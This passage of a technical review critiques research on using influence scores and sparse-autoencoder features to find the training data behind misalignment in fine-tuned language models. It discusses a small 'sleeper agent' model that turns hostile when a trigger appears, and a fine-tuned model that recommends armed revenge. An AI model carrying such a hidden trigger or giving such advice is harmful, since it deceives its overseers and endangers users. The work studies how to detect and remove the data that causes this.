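| Strongest promoters, by influence | about 40% |
| Weakest promoters, by influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, by WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful, by WildGuard | about 47% |

Influence therefore provides information that this classifier misses. Paulo and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten equal bins by influence and trained on each bin separately. The misalignment rate generally rose with influence. It was about 20 points lower for the lowest-influence bin than for a random tenth of the data, and about 20 points higher for the highest-influence bin. When they mixed good advice with bad, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly and could also be used to change the misalignment rate. The same comparison would have been useful on Kowal and colleagues'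 mixed datasets.

Another concern is that influence is computed from responses to the same questions later used to measure misalignment. Paulo and colleagues tried computing influence from half of the questions and testing on all of them, and got similar results. This is only partly reassuring, because the test still included the half they had used.

### Real conversations and an unknown trigger

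Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written and rated by people. About 2–3% of the collection is toxic. They wanted to train a model to follow instructions well without making it more evil. They chose Qwen2-7B-Base because the newer Qwen2.5 could already follow instructions before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score (MTBench) |
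|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of the English conversations | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5%, by Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

Vector Filter, the simplest method, gave the best result. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence on subsets larger than 10% and slightly worse on very small subsets, though the latter difference was within the error bars.

Training on 5% of the data was enough for the full gain in instruction following, but Kowal and colleagues don't discuss how a random 5% would have done. Training on less data generally made the model less evil, so some of the improvement may come from the size of the subset rather than the choice of examples. The scores are also low, at no more than 2.3 out of 100.

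Another limitation of Concept Influence is that it requires knowing which concept to look for. The paper tests a way around this on a small "sleeper agent", a 33-million-parameter story-writing model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then produces hostile text. It uses crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn features from several layers at once. It compares crosscoders from before and after the sleeper training to find features that seemed to be new, then ranks the training data by its influence on those features.

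The best set of features identified the sleeper examples with an average precision of 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for random ranking. The method did not require knowing the trigger, but it did require a clean model and clean data for comparison. The experiment measured only whether the sleeper examples ranked highly, not the effect of training the model without them.

### From examples to themes

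A list of influential examples doesn't show what they have in common, and people reading it may see the pattern they expect. Kowal and colleagues therefore used the Gemma autoencoder mentioned earlier to group Qwen's fine-tuning data. They then added up the influence of the examples in each group, so the scores are additive estimates.

They call the model "Gemma-3-9B Instruct", but Gemma 3 has no 9-billion-parameter version. Gemma 2 does, so they probably used that. Anyone reproducing the groups would need to know which model it was.

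In one example, a model fine-tuned on Misaligned Opinions was asked how to get revenge on someone. It recommended violence with a weapon and made remarks about identity verification, privacy and freedom of speech. With ordinary influence, the top features had labels such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. With Concept Influence, the top features concerned historical oppression and slavery, conspiracy theories, apocalyptic themes, criminality and critiques of society. Nearly all the influence of these features came from the misaligned half of the data.

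The second list is clearly closer to the behaviour, but it is also roughly what one would expect from the dataset, whose misaligned half consists of biased opinions and conspiracy theories. A useful baseline would have been to count which features are more common in the misaligned half, since this might produce a similar list without any influence scores.

The first list may also reflect a weak version of ordinary influence. Paulo and colleagues sample ten responses to each question, subtract the question's average alignment score from each response's score, and weight each response's gradient by the difference. Aligned and misaligned responses then count in opposite directions, so whatever they share tends to cancel out. For example, if the aligned responses to the revenge prompt also mentioned the law, legal terms should matter less. This addresses the same problem as Concept Influence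 without a concept vector.

Kowal and colleagues also report that the top feature for Concept Influence, about slavery and race relations, had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the top feature for ordinary influence. This ratio isn't evidence that Concept Influence works better, because the scores have different units: one is a change in an activation and the other is a change in a loss. Making the vector $v$ ten times as long would multiply every Concept Influence score by ten, raising the ratio to nearly 20,000 without changing the ranking. A fairer comparison would divide each top score by the typical size of the scores from the same method.

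### Removing whole themes

The retraining test for groups is more informative. Kowal and colleagues ranked the features by each method, then removed every example in the top feature, then the next, and so on, until they had removed at least a chosen share of the data. They also did this from the bottom of the ranking. In both directions, the evil score changed more with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

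Concept Influence appears to be better than ordinary influence at concentrating influence in a few broad, related themes. Its top 20% of features covered about 70% of the training examples, compared with about 50% for ordinary influence. It was also more precise, meaning more of the removed examples came from the misaligned half.

Neither observation explains the result very well. High coverage shows only that the top features are common or overlap little. The advantage in precision appeared mainly after half of the data had been removed, so it can't account for much of a difference that begins at 25%. The later advantage is also limited because only half of the dataset is misaligned. At 80% removed, precision can't exceed 62.5%, and random removal would reach 50%.

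Both rankings use the same groups, so the test compares two target functions. It doesn't show that SAE features are a good way to form groups. That would take at least two controls:

- random groups of the same sizes, to show how much of the effect comes from removing that many examples
- clusters of ordinary embeddings, to show whether the autoencoder contributes anything beyond general similarity

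Kowal and colleagues describe neither. Embeddings might do well here, since a cautious, neutral answer is easy to distinguish from an invented conspiracy. They acknowledge this gap and don't claim that autoencoders are "the optimal choice of dataset clustering technique", and they list better methods for group attribution as future work.

They don't compare the predicted effect of any single group with its actual effect either. The test removes many themes together, so a theme with an inflated score could go unnoticed among others that do matter. Checking one feature's score would require retraining without that feature's examples and comparing the change in activation with the summed influence. This would take several runs per feature, because removing one theme may have only a small effect. Even removing the top fifth of the bad career advice lowered the misalignment rate by only about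 five points.

The group test also covers only one model and one dataset, and the results may not carry over to others. Paulo and colleagues found that different models often disagree about which examples matter. For bad advice about cars, the Spearman correlation between most models' influence scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's training data with other models' scores generally had a smaller effect on misalignment than filtering with OLMo's own scores. A theme that matters most for Qwen may therefore matter much less for another model, such as Llama.

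Easily named themes may also fail to capture what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the bad advice for wrongness, potential for harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training examples by any of these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The ratings describe the advice's quality, not its subject, so groups based on subject could still do better. But a plausible label for an influential group may not explain why the group is influential.

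### Describing episodes already sorted by influence

Sparse autoencoders can also help after the influence calculation, rather than defining the groups beforehand. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts problems, each attempt being an episode, and learns from rewards for correct answers. The method computes the dot product of each episode's gradient with the average gradient on a set of good solutions, and discards the episode if the result is negative.

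This improved on ordinary training in most of the experiments, and discarding a random half of the episodes worked less well. The theme-removal test lacks this kind of random control.

To see how the kept and discarded episodes differed, Shu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with only 32 features on embeddings of the episodes. They then had a language model label each feature from the 15 responses that activated it most. The most typical features of the kept episodes were step-by-step arithmetic and explicit equations. Those of the discarded episodes were mostly errors, such as taking a percentage of the wrong quantity or reducing every problem to the answer 1.

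The features have no influence scores here, and changing them wouldn't change which episodes the method keeps, so a bad label can mislead readers without affecting the training. Some labels look doubtful. For example, one feature typical of discarded episodes responds to short calculations that show intermediate steps and end in a single number, which makes it hard to distinguish from features typical of kept episodes. With only 32 features, the autoencoder may be too coarse to separate good short solutions from bad ones.

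### Dividing the influence of one example

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, use features to look inside a single training example. They insert a sparse autoencoder at a middle layer of the model and ask how much of the example's influence depends on each feature. Let $r$ be the example's feature activations and $G(r)$ its loss gradient with respect to the parameters after that layer. With $s = H^{-1}\nabla f$ for those same parameters, the example's influence is $s^\top G(r)$, and the share of feature $j$ is

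$$r_j\,\frac{\partial}{\partial r_j}\left[s^\top G(r)\right].$$

A feature that doesn't fire gets a share of zero. Because $s$ is the same for every feature, one backward pass gives all the shares at once, which made the calculation 10 to 20 times faster in practice. The method then assigns each feature's share to the words that activate it. For a question about why the constellation Orion seems to move across the sky, the most influential training example was a question about when the Earth's rotation makes the stars appear to move. One of its main features fired on "Earth rotating on its axis".

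The shares don't generally add up to the example's influence. Suppose the later part of the model multiplies one feature's activation $r$ by a weight of 1, the correct output is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient with respect to the weight is then $r^2$. With $r=3$ and $s=1$, the influence is 9, but the feature's share is $3 \times 6 = 18$. An exact version would average the derivative over all activations between 0 and 3, which gives a share of 9. Yu and colleagues evaluate the derivative only at the actual activation, here 3, to save computation.

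Yu and colleagues tested their feature ranking on two small language models. Switching off the highest-ranked features changed the models' answers more than switching off the most active, the most frequent or random ones. This suggests that the models rely on the highest-ranked features when they answer. But the test changes activations while the models answer, not the training data, so it doesn't confirm that the models learned their answers from the examples in question. Yu and colleagues don't compare their method with standard attribution methods, because those rank whole examples.

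Adding up a feature's shares over all the training examples doesn't estimate the effect of removing the documents about the theme it represents, even if the shares are exact. The share for a vaccine feature covers only the part of a document's influence that depends on that feature, whereas removing a document about vaccines also removes its style, its grammar and every other subject it mentions.
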